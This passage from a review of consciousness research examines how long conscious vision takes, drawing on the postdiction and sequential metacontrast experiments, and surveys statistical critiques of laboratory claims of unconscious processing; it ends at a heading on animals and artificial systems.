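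In 2025 Michel and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming used such effects to argue, in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, that conscious vision is slow. In masking, for example, a target appears, a mask appears around it 70 milliseconds later, and people report that they never saw the target. If they had become conscious of the target within 70 milliseconds, the mask would have come too late to prevent the experience. So, assuming that the mask does not delay processing of the target, conscious vision of the target must take at least 70 milliseconds. It must take somewhat longer than that, because signals from the mask also need about 50 milliseconds to reach the cortex.

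The same kind of mask has no effect if it appears 130 milliseconds after the target. This doesn't show that people are conscious of the target by then, because some other stimulus might still have an effect at that delay. If a later stimulus can change what people consciously see, they were not yet conscious of the target when that stimulus appeared. Each successful effect therefore sets a lower bound on the time that consciousness takes, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound.

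Researchers have kept raising the lower bound on how long conscious vision takes to arrive. In the Poggendorff illusion, a rectangle that interrupts a slanting straight line makes the two visible parts look misaligned. In 2018 Yoichi Sugita and colleagues found that the illusion still occurs when the rectangle appears 200 milliseconds after the line.

The longest effects come from a display called the sequential metacontrast paradigm. Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, showed people a short vertical line in the centre of a screen, then pairs of lines flanking it, each pair further out than the last. Every line lasted 20 milliseconds, and a new pair appeared about every 40 milliseconds. People saw two streams of lines spreading outwards, but they did not see the central line because the first pair masked it.

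The experimenters split the central line into two halves and shifted the lower half slightly to the left or right, which is called a vernier offset. All the other lines were straight, but people saw the offset in the moving stream even though the central line itself was hidden. The experimenters adjusted the size of the offset until each person identified its direction correctly about 75% of the time.

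They then gave one of the later lines an offset in the opposite direction. When this line appeared 290 or 450 milliseconds after the central line, the two offsets cancelled, and only about half of the answers matched the direction of the first offset. When it appeared after 570 milliseconds, the share fell to about 25%, because people reported the second offset instead.

The experimenters next explained the display to the same ten people and told them to report only the first offset. None of them could when the opposite offset came at 290 milliseconds, but about half could when it came at 450. So the often-quoted figure of 450 milliseconds is true of only some people.

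Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues used three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two cancelled each other, but people could still report the third, even though it came only 160 milliseconds after the second, while the first two were 330 milliseconds apart. Closeness in time alone therefore does not determine which offsets cancel. The researchers concluded that the brain gathers information unconsciously for a few hundred milliseconds, produces a percept, and starts again.

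Researchers have also found a long delay by interfering with the brain directly. When two lines with opposite offsets appear one after the other for 30 milliseconds each, people see a single straight line. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex can shift what they see towards one of the two offsets as late as 360 milliseconds after the first line appears, according to *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*. This experiment used no moving stream, so motion can't fully explain such long delays.

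### How far the result generalises

Fleming and Michel infer that people do not generally become conscious of what they see until at least 350 milliseconds after it appears. They accept that the delay varies and that 450 milliseconds may be extreme. The delay probably varies a good deal, so it is risky to apply a figure from the vernier stream to a face, a ball or James's bear.

In the stream, the delay depends on what people take the lines to be. *Investigating the relationship between subjective perception and unconscious feature integration* describes a version in which the line with the second offset was red and the rest were white. The two offsets cancelled for people who saw the red line as part of the moving stream, but much less for people who saw it pop out. *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* suggests that the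 demands of processing motion may lengthen the delay and that people may become conscious of other things sooner. The Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Expectations speed up conscious perception* reports that people consciously recognise something faster when they know what they are about to see.

It is also unclear which part of perception is delayed. The second offset changes whether the lines look straight but not whether people see a moving stream, and they might become conscious of the stream long before its finer details are settled. Phillips makes this point in one of the 34 commentaries the journal published in 2026. People detect that something is there, and especially that it is moving, sooner than they can tell what it is like. He thinks there may be no single moment when a person becomes conscious of a thing, only a rough experience that gains detail and changes. Balsdon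 and Jovanovic, in *What's taking so long for conscious vision?*, also question whether such a flexible process has a strict lower limit.

Theories of consciousness disagree about the timing, so they can't settle it. According to the local recurrence theory, we become conscious of a stimulus within about 150 milliseconds, when feedback loops form within the visual areas. According to the global neuronal workspace theory, it takes about 350 milliseconds, because the information must first become available to many systems across the brain. Michel and Doerig had already used long postdictive effects to argue against local theories like the first in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*.

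Brain recordings have not settled when conscious vision arrives either. Researchers have found activity that differs between seen and unseen stimuli at various times between 130 and 350 milliseconds after the stimulus. But this activity might precede, accompany or result from the experience, so its timing doesn't establish when the experience begins.

Railo, Revonsuo and Koivisto (2015), in *Behavioral and electrophysiological evidence for fast emergence of visual consciousness*, used a more direct method. They asked people to press a button as soon as they consciously saw a target, and to do nothing if they didn't. Afterwards the participants rated how well they had seen it. People could respond in just over 200 milliseconds, and if the experience caused the response, it must have come even earlier. Arstila and Railo (2026), in *Too slow to see?*, use evidence of this kind to argue that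 conscious vision can emerge at around 200 milliseconds and guide behaviour. They also object that Fleming and Michel base a general claim on rare effects.

Fleming and Michel could reply that an unconscious signal might have triggered the button press, with the experience arriving in time for the rating. People may be unable to follow the instruction to respond only to a conscious experience. But Fleming and Michel need an independent reason to prefer this explanation, and their main one is their reading of postdiction.

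### The sensory-horizons argument

Fleming and Michel's larger aim was to work out what conscious vision is for. If conscious vision takes 350 milliseconds or more to arise, anything people do with their eyes or hands before that must depend on unconscious signals. Conscious vision would be useful only to an animal that has time to wait for it. How long an animal can wait depends partly on how far it can see, a distance they call its *sensory horizon*.

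Water scatters and absorbs light. A beam of bluish light travels up to 24 metres in clear ocean before losing 63% of its strength, compared with only 2 to 7 metres in coastal or fresh water and more than 25,000 metres in air. Fleming and Michel say that many fish see a predator only when it is one or two body lengths away, which leaves time for little except a reflex. When vertebrates moved on to land about 400 million years ago, their visual range grew about a hundredfold. Since volume increases with the cube of distance, they could survey about a million times as much space.

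An animal that sees a predator across a valley has time to compare escape routes. In 2020 Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver simulated prey that either planned ahead or relied on habit. Planning improved survival most in moderately cluttered surroundings, where a predator can disappear behind one object and reappear from behind another.

An animal that plans by imagining events, such as a dog jumping a fence, must not mistake them for events it sees. It must also decide when it has looked for long enough. Fleming and Michel propose that a single mechanism solves both problems by monitoring how reliable the brain's signals are and marking some of them as a true picture of the world at that moment. In their view, the marked signals are the ones people consciously experience.

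They predict that this mechanism will gather evidence for longer when signals are unreliable. The title of one study of the vernier stream suggests otherwise: *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*. If the delay depends on how much the brain has to process and not on the quality of the evidence, it is less likely to result from waiting for a reliable picture.

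Some commentators dispute the facts about fish. Allen, in *Fish see further than you might think*, argues that the things that matter to fish are far enough away to leave them more than 450 milliseconds to respond. A predator approaching at two metres per second takes half a second to cover even one metre. Browning and Veit (2026), in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, also appeal to what aquatic animals can sense, and suggest that consciousness has older evolutionary roots and an important role in slow decisions. If these critics are right, slow conscious vision could have been useful long before any animal lived on land, though this alone doesn't show which animals have it.

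Even if Fleming and Michel were right about fish, the timing of consciousness could only rule out functions it is too slow to perform, not identify the one it has. In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig point out that planning and keeping imagination apart from perception could both happen without consciousness. They helped discover the effects in the vernier stream, and Herzog has long argued that conscious perception is slow, so their objection doesn't come from a dislike of the delay.

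Fleming and Michel, in *Looking ahead*, responded to the commentaries and still concluded that sensory horizons place powerful constraints on theories of consciousness.

### A pitch that arrives in 375 milliseconds

If consciousness is this slow, people might be expected to notice the delay. Fleming and Michel consider a baseball batter facing a pitch at 100 miles per hour (161 km/h), which reaches him in about 375 milliseconds. With a delay of 350 milliseconds, he would still be experiencing the ball leaving the pitcher's hand when he swung and hit it. Yet batters feel that they see the ball coming and hit it as it arrives.

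Fleming and Michel answer by distinguishing when an experience happens from when the events in it seem to happen. Someone who watches a match on television with a delay of several seconds still sees the bat meet the ball at the right moment, because the pictures of both are delayed equally. Likewise, the batter's experience could show the bat and ball meeting even if it occurs a third of a second afterwards. This answers the objection well by explaining why a long delay would be hard to notice, but it isn't evidence of a long delay, since a short one would be just as hard to notice.

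The example can also show how much depends on the length of the delay. At 100 miles per hour, the ball travels about 44.7 metres per second and covers some 16.8 metres in 375 milliseconds. Suppose that the swing itself takes 150 milliseconds, so that the batter has to start it 225 milliseconds after the pitcher lets go. If the delay is constant, he will have consciously seen this much of the ball's flight:

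| Delay before he is conscious of the ball | When he starts to swing | When the ball reaches the bat |
|---|---|---|
| 120 ms | 4.7 m | 11.4 m |
| 200 ms | 1.1 m | 7.8 m |
| 350 ms | None | 1.1 m |
| 450 ms | None | None |

Even on Arstila and Railo's estimate of 200 milliseconds, the batter has consciously seen only about a metre of the ball's flight when he has to decide whether to swing. So he can't be relying much on a conscious view of the ball, unless the delay is near the shortest that most researchers allow. Unconscious signals take time as well, so he may not be relying on an unconscious view either. He may rely largely on how the pitcher moved before releasing the ball, which he had plenty of time to see consciously.

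Many ordinary decisions are slower than that, so whether conscious perception can contribute to them depends more on which estimate is right. According to a review in the magazine Inference, people typically decide within about 300 milliseconds of the event that prompts the decision. Conscious perception could contribute to such decisions if it takes 200 milliseconds, but it comes too late for most of them if it takes 450.

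### Whether people experience the first event and then lose it

The argument so far assumes that people have not yet experienced an event if a later one can still change what they report about it. But they might have experienced it and then forgotten it. In the vernier stream, a participant might see the lines as shifted to the left for a few hundred milliseconds, until the opposite offset makes her see them as straight and remember them that way.

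Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams, in *On the speed of conscious perception*, trace this problem to a 1992 paper by Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne. In what Dennett and Kinsbourne called the Orwellian version, the brain rewrites the record of an experience that did occur. In the Stalinesque version, the brain fabricates the evidence before any experience occurs, as in a show trial. They argued that nothing a person said or did could distinguish the two.

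Fleming and Michel first reply that the Orwellian explanation is ad hoc. It could also be applied to ordinary masking, by saying that people see the target and instantly forget it, but even philosophers and scientists who believe in experiences that people can't report rarely say this. Participants in a masking experiment are looking at the right place with nothing else to do, and they have every opportunity to report the target. The same is true of participants watching the vernier stream.

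Turner and colleagues show that someone could treat the two cases differently without being arbitrary. If people become conscious of a stimulus after about 150 milliseconds, a mask that follows the target after 70 milliseconds can stop it from reaching consciousness. An opposite offset that follows after 450 milliseconds would be too late to do that, so it must be changing an experience that has already begun. This position is consistent, though it may not describe what actually happens.

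As their second reply, Fleming and Michel cite an experiment that Nelson Cowan and Emily Greenspahn published in 1995. On half the trials, a target appeared on the left of the screen and then, 100 milliseconds later, on the right, so that it seemed to move across. On the other half, it appeared on the left twice, so people couldn't know that it would move until it appeared on the right. In one condition they had to respond when the target seemed to pass the midpoint, and in the other when it seemed to reach the end.

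Nothing appeared at the midpoint, so the brain has to fill in that part of the movement after the second flash. If people first see the target on the right and the brain then adds the movement to their memory, they should respond sooner to the endpoint than to the midpoint. But they responded equally quickly to both, so Fleming and Michel conclude that the whole movement enters consciousness at once.

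The result counts against that version of the Orwellian explanation, but there are others. Turner and colleagues describe models in which the brain keeps a running estimate of the last few moments as well as the present, and revises all of it whenever new information comes in. The midpoint and the endpoint would then become available together, even if consciousness is fast. Phillips suggests that people may get a bare impression of movement, without a definite location, just as they see the second target, and could use it to respond to the midpoint. The experiment also used a gap of only 100 milliseconds, so it can't show what happens in the 450 milliseconds of the vernier stream.

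Phillips also cites evidence that people briefly have access to what they later lose. Around 2000, Joel Lachter, Frank Durgin and colleagues asked people to tell a masked target from a display of masks alone. Participants did much better when they had to answer quickly than when they answered slowly. This would be surprising if the mask had kept the target out of consciousness from the start.

Fleming and Michel could say that the quick answers relied on unconscious information, as they do about fast eye movements. That would fit the results equally well, which is why the dispute is so hard to resolve. Both sides agree that information about the target was in the brain and guided an answer for a short time before disappearing, but they disagree about whether it was conscious during that time.

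Turner and colleagues think Fleming and Michel have confused the time over which the brain combines information with the time before a person becomes conscious of anything. Postdiction measures the first, and it measures the second only if consciousness has to wait until the combining is finished, which is the point in dispute. This criticism seems right. The fast eye movements are still good evidence for action before experience, because they begin sooner than almost anyone thinks conscious vision can. For responses that take between about 150 and 450 milliseconds, it is unsettled whether the action or the experience comes first.

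Turner and colleagues suggest testing whether a stream with two opposite offsets looks the same as a stream with none. If people could tell them apart, or were more confident about one than the other, the cancelled offsets would have left some trace in experience. They also suggest looking for moments when the brain commits to an interpretation. In a 2018 study of speech, Laura Gwilliams and colleagues found signs that the brain settles whether an ambiguous sound was a "b" or a "p" only after about 450 milliseconds, which gives the rest of the word time to influence the choice. Such a delay would make slow consciousness more plausible, at least for speech.

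### Any word except the one just flashed

When Pisella's participants moved fast, they could not stop their hands from following the target. Other experiments suggest that this limit is more general, and that unnoticed information can push people towards a response but can't help them avoid one.

The psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced a way to test this in 1991. In a typical version, a word such as "referee" flashes on a screen, and the participant then sees the letters "ref" and has to complete them with any word *except* the one that just appeared. When people see "referee" clearly, they easily write "reference" or "refuse" instead. When it flashes too briefly for them to notice, they write "referee" more often than if it had not appeared at all. The flash makes the word come to mind, but people can't follow the instruction to reject it because they didn't notice it.

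Jacoby combined this exclusion task with an inclusion task, in which people try to complete the letters with the flashed word. Let C be the probability that someone consciously perceives the word, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically if they don't. In the inclusion task, people write the word in both cases. In the exclusion task, they write it only if it comes to mind without their having consciously perceived it:

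inclusion rate = C + A(1 − C)

exclusion rate = A(1 − C)

Subtracting the exclusion rate from the inclusion rate gives C, and dividing the exclusion rate by (1 − C) gives A. If people write "referee" 60% of the time in the inclusion task and 30% in the exclusion task, C is 0.30 and A is 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. If people who were never shown the word write it 20% of the time, the flash has more than doubled the chance that it comes to mind automatically.

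The calculation assumes that participants who consciously perceive the word will leave it out. A participant who sees it only faintly might not be sure enough to do so, and the formula would count her answer as automatic. Her criterion therefore matters as much here as when she reports "seen" or "not seen". In 2014 Kristian Sandberg and colleagues reported evidence that people have weak conscious experiences in exclusion tasks. If so, people may fail to leave a word out because they saw it dimly, rather than because they did not see it.

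The blindsight patient GY showed the same difficulty. In 2008 Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey showed him a striped patch in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to name the *opposite* position. He did this easily in the sighted half of his visual field. In the blind half, he tended to name the patch's real position, and more often when the patch had higher contrast. This counts against the idea that he saw the patch dimly and was just cautious about reporting it, since a stronger experience should have made the instruction easier to follow.

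Fleming and Michel take such results to show that unconscious information supports habits and reflexes, whereas flexible control requires consciousness. Their claim about flexible control is better supported than their claim about habits and reflexes. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora tested whether cues that people don't consciously see can trigger habits they have learned, and concluded that even habits require the cue to be conscious.

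## The re-examination of laboratory evidence for unconscious processing, 2015 to 2026

Most laboratory claims about unconscious processing rest on two statistical tests. If people's answers on the direct measure are not significantly better than chance, the experimenter concludes that they were unaware of the stimulus. If the indirect measure still shows a significant effect, she concludes that they processed it unconsciously.

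Since 2015, several researchers have argued that this conclusion doesn't follow, regardless of how awareness should be measured. They have re-examined some of the field's most cited experiments and found that the published numbers rarely support it. Other researchers think these critics set the wrong standard, because people's correct guesses may themselves be unconscious.

### Two errors in the usual inference

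One error is to treat a nonsignificant result on the direct test as evidence that people saw nothing. A short test can easily miss a weak ability to see the stimulus, and the direct test is usually shorter than the indirect one. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 studies in which the direct test averaged 82 trials and the indirect test averaged 335.

The other error is to assume that a clear indirect effect means the responses carried a lot of information about the stimulus. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, illustrate this with newborn babies. Girls weigh slightly less than boys, so someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55% of the time. But if a researcher compares the average weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, the difference is clear. She might conclude that the weights contained more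 information about sex than the guesser had, although the guesser knew every weight.

The same thing can happen with reaction times. Suppose 20 people judge whether a visible digit is larger or smaller than five. Each does 200 trials on which a hidden digit is on the same side of five as the visible one, and 200 on which it isn't. They respond 5 milliseconds faster on average when the two match. Each person's reaction times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and the true effect is the same for everyone. Then:

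standard error of one person's effect = 100 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 10 ms

standard error of the average over 20 people = 10/√20 ≈ 2.24 ms

t = 5/2.24 ≈ 2.2

With 20 people, a t above about 2.1 is significant, so the experimenter reports that the hidden digits influenced people. But a single reaction time is almost no help in telling whether a trial was a matching one. Reaction times on matching trials and on the others are centred 5 milliseconds apart and have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, which gives a d′ of 0.05. Someone who called every fast response a match would be right 51% of the time.

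Suppose people have this much information when the experimenter asks them about the hidden digit. They answer 50 questions each, or 1,000 in total, and get about 510 right. The standard error is about 16 answers, so 510 is hard to distinguish from the 500 expected from guessing. Only about one such experiment in ten would find a significant result.

| | Reaction times | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
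| Trials per person | 400 | 50 |
| d′ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correct on a single trial | 51% | 51% |
| Expected t | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Usual conclusion | The digit had an effect | People were unaware of the digit |

The experimenter would claim to have found unconscious processing, although both measures were equally sensitive and a single weak signal could explain both results. Asking people 400 direct questions would only partly solve the problem. The expected t would rise only to about 1.8, because each answer is either right or wrong, while a reaction time also measures how fast someone was.

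Meyen and colleagues accept that the usual inference would work if people's sensitivity on the direct question were exactly zero, because any real indirect effect requires sensitivity above zero. But researchers can only estimate sensitivity, always with a margin of error.

### Keeping only the people who scored at chance

Some researchers introduce another bias by discarding participants who did well on the direct test. They reasonably want to exclude anyone who saw the stimulus, but a score on a short test depends partly on luck.

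Suppose everyone in a large group can identify a hidden digit 54% of the time, and each person answers 50 questions. About a third will get 25 or fewer right through bad luck. If the researcher keeps only these people, their average score will be about 46%, and they will seem to have seen nothing. If she tests them again, they will score about 54%. Their reaction times will show the same effect as everyone else's, so the digit will seem to have influenced people who were unaware of it.

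Because people differ in how well they see, discarding those who score well on a test of awareness removes some who were aware of the stimulus. However, those who remain still tend to see better than their scores suggest. This is an example of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people chosen for unusual scores to score closer to the average next time. Of the 15 studies that Meyen and colleagues reanalysed, five had this problem, which may explain why those five produced some of the largest apparent signs of unconscious processing. Discarding individual trials because the participant reported seeing something carries the same risk, since those reports also contain errors.

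In 1995 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues proposed a way to keep everyone in the analysis. They plotted each person's indirect effect against their direct score, fitted a line, and read off the predicted effect at a direct score of zero. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* (Prieto, Montoro and colleagues, 2025) explains why this doesn't remove the bias. Errors in the direct scores make the line too flat, which usually makes the predicted effect at zero too large. Newer Bayesian methods are meant to correct for these errors, but Jimenez and colleagues point out that these methods still depend on a good direct test. If the test is too hard, people who had some awareness will appear to have had none.

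### Comparing the two measures on one scale

Researchers can correct the double-test error by calculating how sensitive each measure was and testing the difference. In 2015 Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg did this for a study by Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues, in which people supposedly detected liars better unconsciously than consciously. When asked directly which suspects were lying, participants were right 49.6% of the time. But a masked picture of a liar made them quicker to categorise words like "deceitful". Franz and von Luxburg used each reaction time to guess whether the suspect had lied, and were right 50.6% of the time. The two figures did not differ significantly.

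Meyen and colleagues developed this into a general method. They sort each person's reaction times into a faster and a slower half, treat the faster half as guesses that the hidden and visible stimuli matched, and calculate d′ from how often those guesses are right. If this d′ is reliably higher than the d′ for the direct question, there is an *indirect task advantage*. Without such an advantage, weak conscious perception could explain both results.

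Meyen and colleagues tried the method on a well-known experiment from 1998, in which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues hid digits and number words. People responded 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five as the visible one. The direct tests gave d′ values of 0.2 and 0.3, which were not significant, but only six or seven people had taken each test. When Meyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 people, the direct d′ was 0.26 and highly significant. The indirect d′ was 0.25, so either measure would identify a trial correctly about 55% of the time. When they kept only the first 112 direct trials from the first seven people, to match the original study, d′ was slightly higher at 0.31 but no longer significant. The original participants may therefore have seemed unaware only because so few were tested.

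For most older studies, nobody can obtain the individual reaction times any more. Meyen and colleagues therefore worked out how to estimate d′ from the published t. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the formula is

d′ ≈ t × √((q² + 4/K)/N)

Here N is the number of people, K is the number of trials each person did, and q² measures how much people differ in their true sensitivity. In the example with the 5-millisecond effect, N is 20, K is 400, t is 2.24 and q² is 0, which gives the correct d′ of 0.05. A reader of a published paper doesn't know q², so Meyen and colleagues used 0.0225, the largest value they thought plausible, to give claims of unconscious processing the benefit of the doubt. The more people differ, the larger the average effect has to be to produce a given t, so using this value in the example would nearly double the estimate to 0.09.

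Even so, only 8 of the 44 comparisons they made in the 15 studies showed an indirect task advantage. One showed the opposite, and the other 35 showed no reliable difference. No study showed an advantage in every condition for which it had claimed one.

Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, applied the method to 16 brain-imaging studies with 80 experimental conditions. Brain activity was reliably more sensitive than people's answers in 8 conditions and less sensitive in 2. The remaining 70 showed no reliable difference, although the original researchers had taken all 80 as evidence of unconscious processing.

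If there were no true differences, about two conditions would show an advantage by chance, so eight is more than expected. But all eight came from three studies. The largest advantage was in a 2008 study of hidden faces and houses, where d′ was 0.69 for brain activity and −0.05 for people's answers. Only five people took that direct test, with 77 trials each.

### What the comparisons leave open

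These reanalyses do not show that unconscious processing is absent. Concluding that would repeat the mistake of treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no difference. According to Meyen and colleagues, the 1998 study had only a 46% chance of revealing an indirect task advantage even if its participants had been completely unaware of the numbers. Streicher and colleagues accept that many of their own comparisons were imprecise, mainly because the direct tests were short, but reply that researchers should collect more data rather than return to a faulty inference. This is a good answer, but it leaves most of the old studies inconclusive.

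The comparison can also underestimate how much information the brain holds. In one of the imaging studies, by Timo Stein and colleagues (2021), people could tell clearly visible faces from houses with a d′ of 4.5, yet the d′ calculated from activity in an area that helps to recognise objects was only 0.4. The scan had captured a small fraction of the information the brain evidently had. A hidden face could therefore leave considerable information in the brain and still produce no advantage in the scan. Reaction times probably lose information too, since they also depend on how alert someone is and how quickly they press the key.

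Other features of the studies, however, favour the indirect measure. Streicher and colleagues reanalysed only the results that the original researchers had presented as evidence of unconscious processing, and these tended to be the strongest. In some studies, participants had to remember a stimulus until they answered, whereas the scanner recorded their brain activity as they saw it. A computer program could also use the whole set of scans to find the best way to sort them, while participants had to decide trial by trial.

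The imaging results depend on a value of q² from a single study, Stein's, though using the highest estimate from that study's other conditions would hardly have changed them. Streicher and colleagues excluded all studies of patients, so their results have no bearing on blindsight. They also excluded studies that measured awareness only by asking people what they had experienced. If people sincerely say they saw nothing but still guess correctly, this kind of comparison can't show whether their guesses were conscious.

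A few experiments do seem to show an indirect task advantage. Meyen and colleagues mention Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's octagon experiment, where both measures were choices between the same pairs of shapes and so are directly comparable. But to demonstrate unconscious processing, researchers must also show that the direct question measured awareness, and in that experiment it measured memory.

### Words that people said they had not seen

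The comparison method is also unreliable if unconscious processing helps people answer the direct question, because both measures could then be equally sensitive even though people experienced nothing. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024) argue in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* that it does help them.

The experiment used a *liminal prime*, a hidden word that people see on some trials but not on others. Forty Hebrew-speaking students saw the name of an animal for 58 milliseconds between two masks. A second animal name usually followed in plain view, and the students judged whether that animal was larger or smaller than a shoebox. They then rated how well they had seen the hidden word, from 0 if they had seen only the masks to 3 if they could name it. On a fifth of the trials, a row of Ws replaced the second name, and the students had to judge the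 size of the hidden animal instead. They did not know which task to do until the hidden word had gone.

The table shows how much faster they responded when the two animals were on the same side of the shoebox, and how often they judged the hidden animal correctly.

| Rating of the hidden word | Effect in the faster half of responses | Effect in the slower half | Correct about the hidden animal |
|---|---|---|---|
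| 0: nothing | 10 ms | −2 ms | 58% |
| 1: a glimpse or one letter | −3 ms | 0 ms | 57% |
| 2: several letters | 18 ms | 23 ms | 67% |
| 3: a word they could name | 28 ms | 27 ms | 82% |

Words rated 2 or 3 affected both fast and slow responses, whereas words rated 0 affected only the fast ones. Micher and colleagues reason that if people had seen some of the words they rated 0, those words should have affected slow responses too. They conclude that the ratings were accurate and that unconscious processing must explain why 58% of the answers were correct.

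A rough calculation shows how strong this argument is. If people could only guess when they truly saw nothing, about a quarter of the trials rated 0 would have to be as accurate as those rated 3 to bring the average up to 58%. That many mislabelled trials would produce an effect of about 7 milliseconds in both the faster and slower halves of responses. The slower half showed an effect of −2 milliseconds, which is weak evidence against mislabelling. People are also unlikely to have mislabelled so many words they could name. The argument is weaker if they mislabelled faint glimpses instead, because words rated 1 had no effect on slow responses either. The lack of an effect on slow responses therefore does not show that people saw nothing. Micher and colleagues suspect that students often chose 1 when they had blinked or stopped paying attention, but they have only informal reports to support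 this.

The statistics also have a weakness. Micher and colleagues tested the faster and slower halves separately and found a significant effect in only one. Their argument requires the two effects to differ, but they do not report a test of that difference. This is close to the error that Meyen and colleagues criticise. It is less worrying because an earlier study from the same laboratory and Dehaene's 1998 experiment had found the same pattern.

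Micher and colleagues found that on trials with no hidden word, responses were no faster before a rating of 0 than before a rating of 3. They argue from this that the result is not explained by a tendency to say "nothing" after a quick response. They also replaced eight students who often reported seeing words when there were none. Stockart and colleagues warn that removing such people can leave a group that is too cautious, and so more likely to rate a faint experience as nothing. Jimenez and colleagues suggest that words rated 0 may have produced a weaker signal, perhaps because attention varied, and that a weak signal may affect only fast responses.

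Micher and colleagues propose a good test of their argument. If researchers encouraged people to rate even faint experiences as 0, slow responses on trials rated 0 should begin to show an effect. If they did not, the difference between fast and slow responses would not be a reliable sign of whether people were aware.

### Whether people can discriminate what they cannot detect

Nine years earlier, an experiment in Peters and Lau (2015), *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, had suggested the opposite. In their informal survey of researchers, 94% believed in subliminal perception, although 64% did not think anyone had convincingly demonstrated it. Peters and Lau wanted a test whose results would not depend on how cautious people were about saying "I saw it".

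Nine people saw two bursts of masks on each trial, with a tilted striped patch hidden in only one of them. They had to say for each burst whether the patch tilted left or right, and to bet on one of their two answers. If someone perceived the tilt unconsciously, judging it would feel the same as guessing about a blank, so they would get the tilt right more often than chance but bet at random.

Each participant completed 2,600 trials, and none showed this pattern. As soon as they could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the correct burst better than chance. The same happened when three of them repeated the experiment with feedback, knowing that one burst was always blank.

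When people judged the tilt correctly 75% of the time, however, they bet on the burst with the patch only 69% of the time. A computer model that used all the available information did much the same, so the gap need not mean that awareness lagged behind performance. The tilt judgement depends on one noisy burst, whereas the bet compares two, so even a perfect observer will sometimes be more confident about the blank. Peters and Lau concluded that people who can discriminate a stimulus better than chance probably have some conscious experience of it.

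Phillips agrees with this conclusion but doubts that the experiment adds much support. Participants may have bet on whichever burst seemed to contain a patch, without considering how likely they were to be right about its tilt. The experiment would then repeat the old finding that people who can identify a stimulus can generally also detect it. In a control experiment, Peters and Lau asked which burst looked more visible and got very similar results, which fits Phillips's interpretation.

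Berger and Mylopoulos suggested instead that people perceived the patch unconsciously, and that this gave them a hunch that something had been there. On their account, the hunch was conscious but not visual, and people used it to place their bets. Peters and Lau had already said that they would count a reliable hunch as awareness. Phillips objects that the explanation needs unconscious perception, a hunch, and a tendency to mistake the hunch for seeing, when one weak conscious signal would be enough. His explanation is simpler, but GY and P4 did describe such feelings, so hunches aren't far-fetched.

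Michel and Lau's point about vague awareness in blindsight raises a further difficulty, since someone could bet on the burst in which something flickered and still judge the tilt unconsciously. Jimenez and colleagues describe a newer version of the experiment that deals with this. Both bursts contain a stimulus, but only one has the feature that people must judge. If people judge the feature better than chance but find the two bursts equally visible, they have probably discriminated it without awareness.

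Peters and Lau did not test whether a hidden stimulus can speed up responses to a visible one, and they say their results can't rule this out. But they think people call stimuli "unseen" when they are hard to see compared with the others in the experiment, and this explanation applies to the hidden animal names. The students could name 28% of the hidden words that came before a visible animal, so a faint glimpse might well have seemed like nothing by comparison. Micher and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this mixture of words the students could and couldn't name. They argue that if almost every word had been invisible, the students would have got into the habit of pressing 0.

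### A design that both sides could accept

Stockart and colleagues include researchers from both traditions, among them Meyen, Micher and Lamy. Most of the group agreed that experimenters should ask people both to judge the hidden stimulus and to say what they experienced, if possible on the same trials as the indirect measure. Some trials should contain no stimulus, to show how often people report seeing things that aren't there. The direct test should also have enough trials to detect a weak ability to see the stimulus. 78% preferred a four-point scale of clarity for the reports, though some members strongly objected.

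Asking so many questions adds tasks that can weaken the indirect effect, and people may confuse the hidden stimulus with the visible one when they answer. Replacing the visible stimulus with a neutral symbol on some trials, as in the experiment with animal names, avoids this confusion but makes people switch between tasks.

The two sides would still look for different results. Researchers who judge awareness by forced choices would want the indirect measure to be reliably more sensitive than the direct one, in the same people and with a similar number of trials. Researchers who rely on reports would accept correct guesses about a stimulus that people say they did not experience, if there was good evidence that those people weren't just being cautious in what they reported.

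Both sides could accept a result in which people reported no experience, their forced choices were at chance in a long test, and the indirect measure was clearly more sensitive. This is feasible for an effect as large as the one in Dehaene's experiment. Meyen and colleagues calculated that a study of 24 people with 256 trials on each measure would have a better than 95% chance of detecting the indirect measure's advantage if the direct d′ was truly zero. Small effects are much harder to test. A study with 20 participants would need roughly 2,000 trials per person on each measure to have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage behind a 5-millisecond effect with a d′ of 0.05, even if all participants were equally sensitive.

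Researchers would also have to agree on the analysis in advance. Prieto and colleagues ran four experiments with hidden shapes made up of smaller shapes, and measured awareness by forced choice and by report. The measures agreed closely, but two ways of modelling the data led to different conclusions about how much people had processed unconsciously. Correct choices about a hidden shape counted as a sign of awareness in one model, and in the other as a sign of processing that might or might not be conscious.

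Another design does not require researchers to show that awareness was zero. Jimenez and colleagues describe studies that look for a change that improves people's answers to the direct question but reduces the indirect effect. For example, a longer gap before the mask might help people identify a hidden digit but reduce its effect on their reaction times. If both measures increased with the strength of a single signal, they should rise and fall together. If they moved in opposite directions, people must have had more than one source of information about the digit, but researchers would still have to show that one of those sources was unconscious.

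## Judging awareness from behaviour in animals and artificial systems

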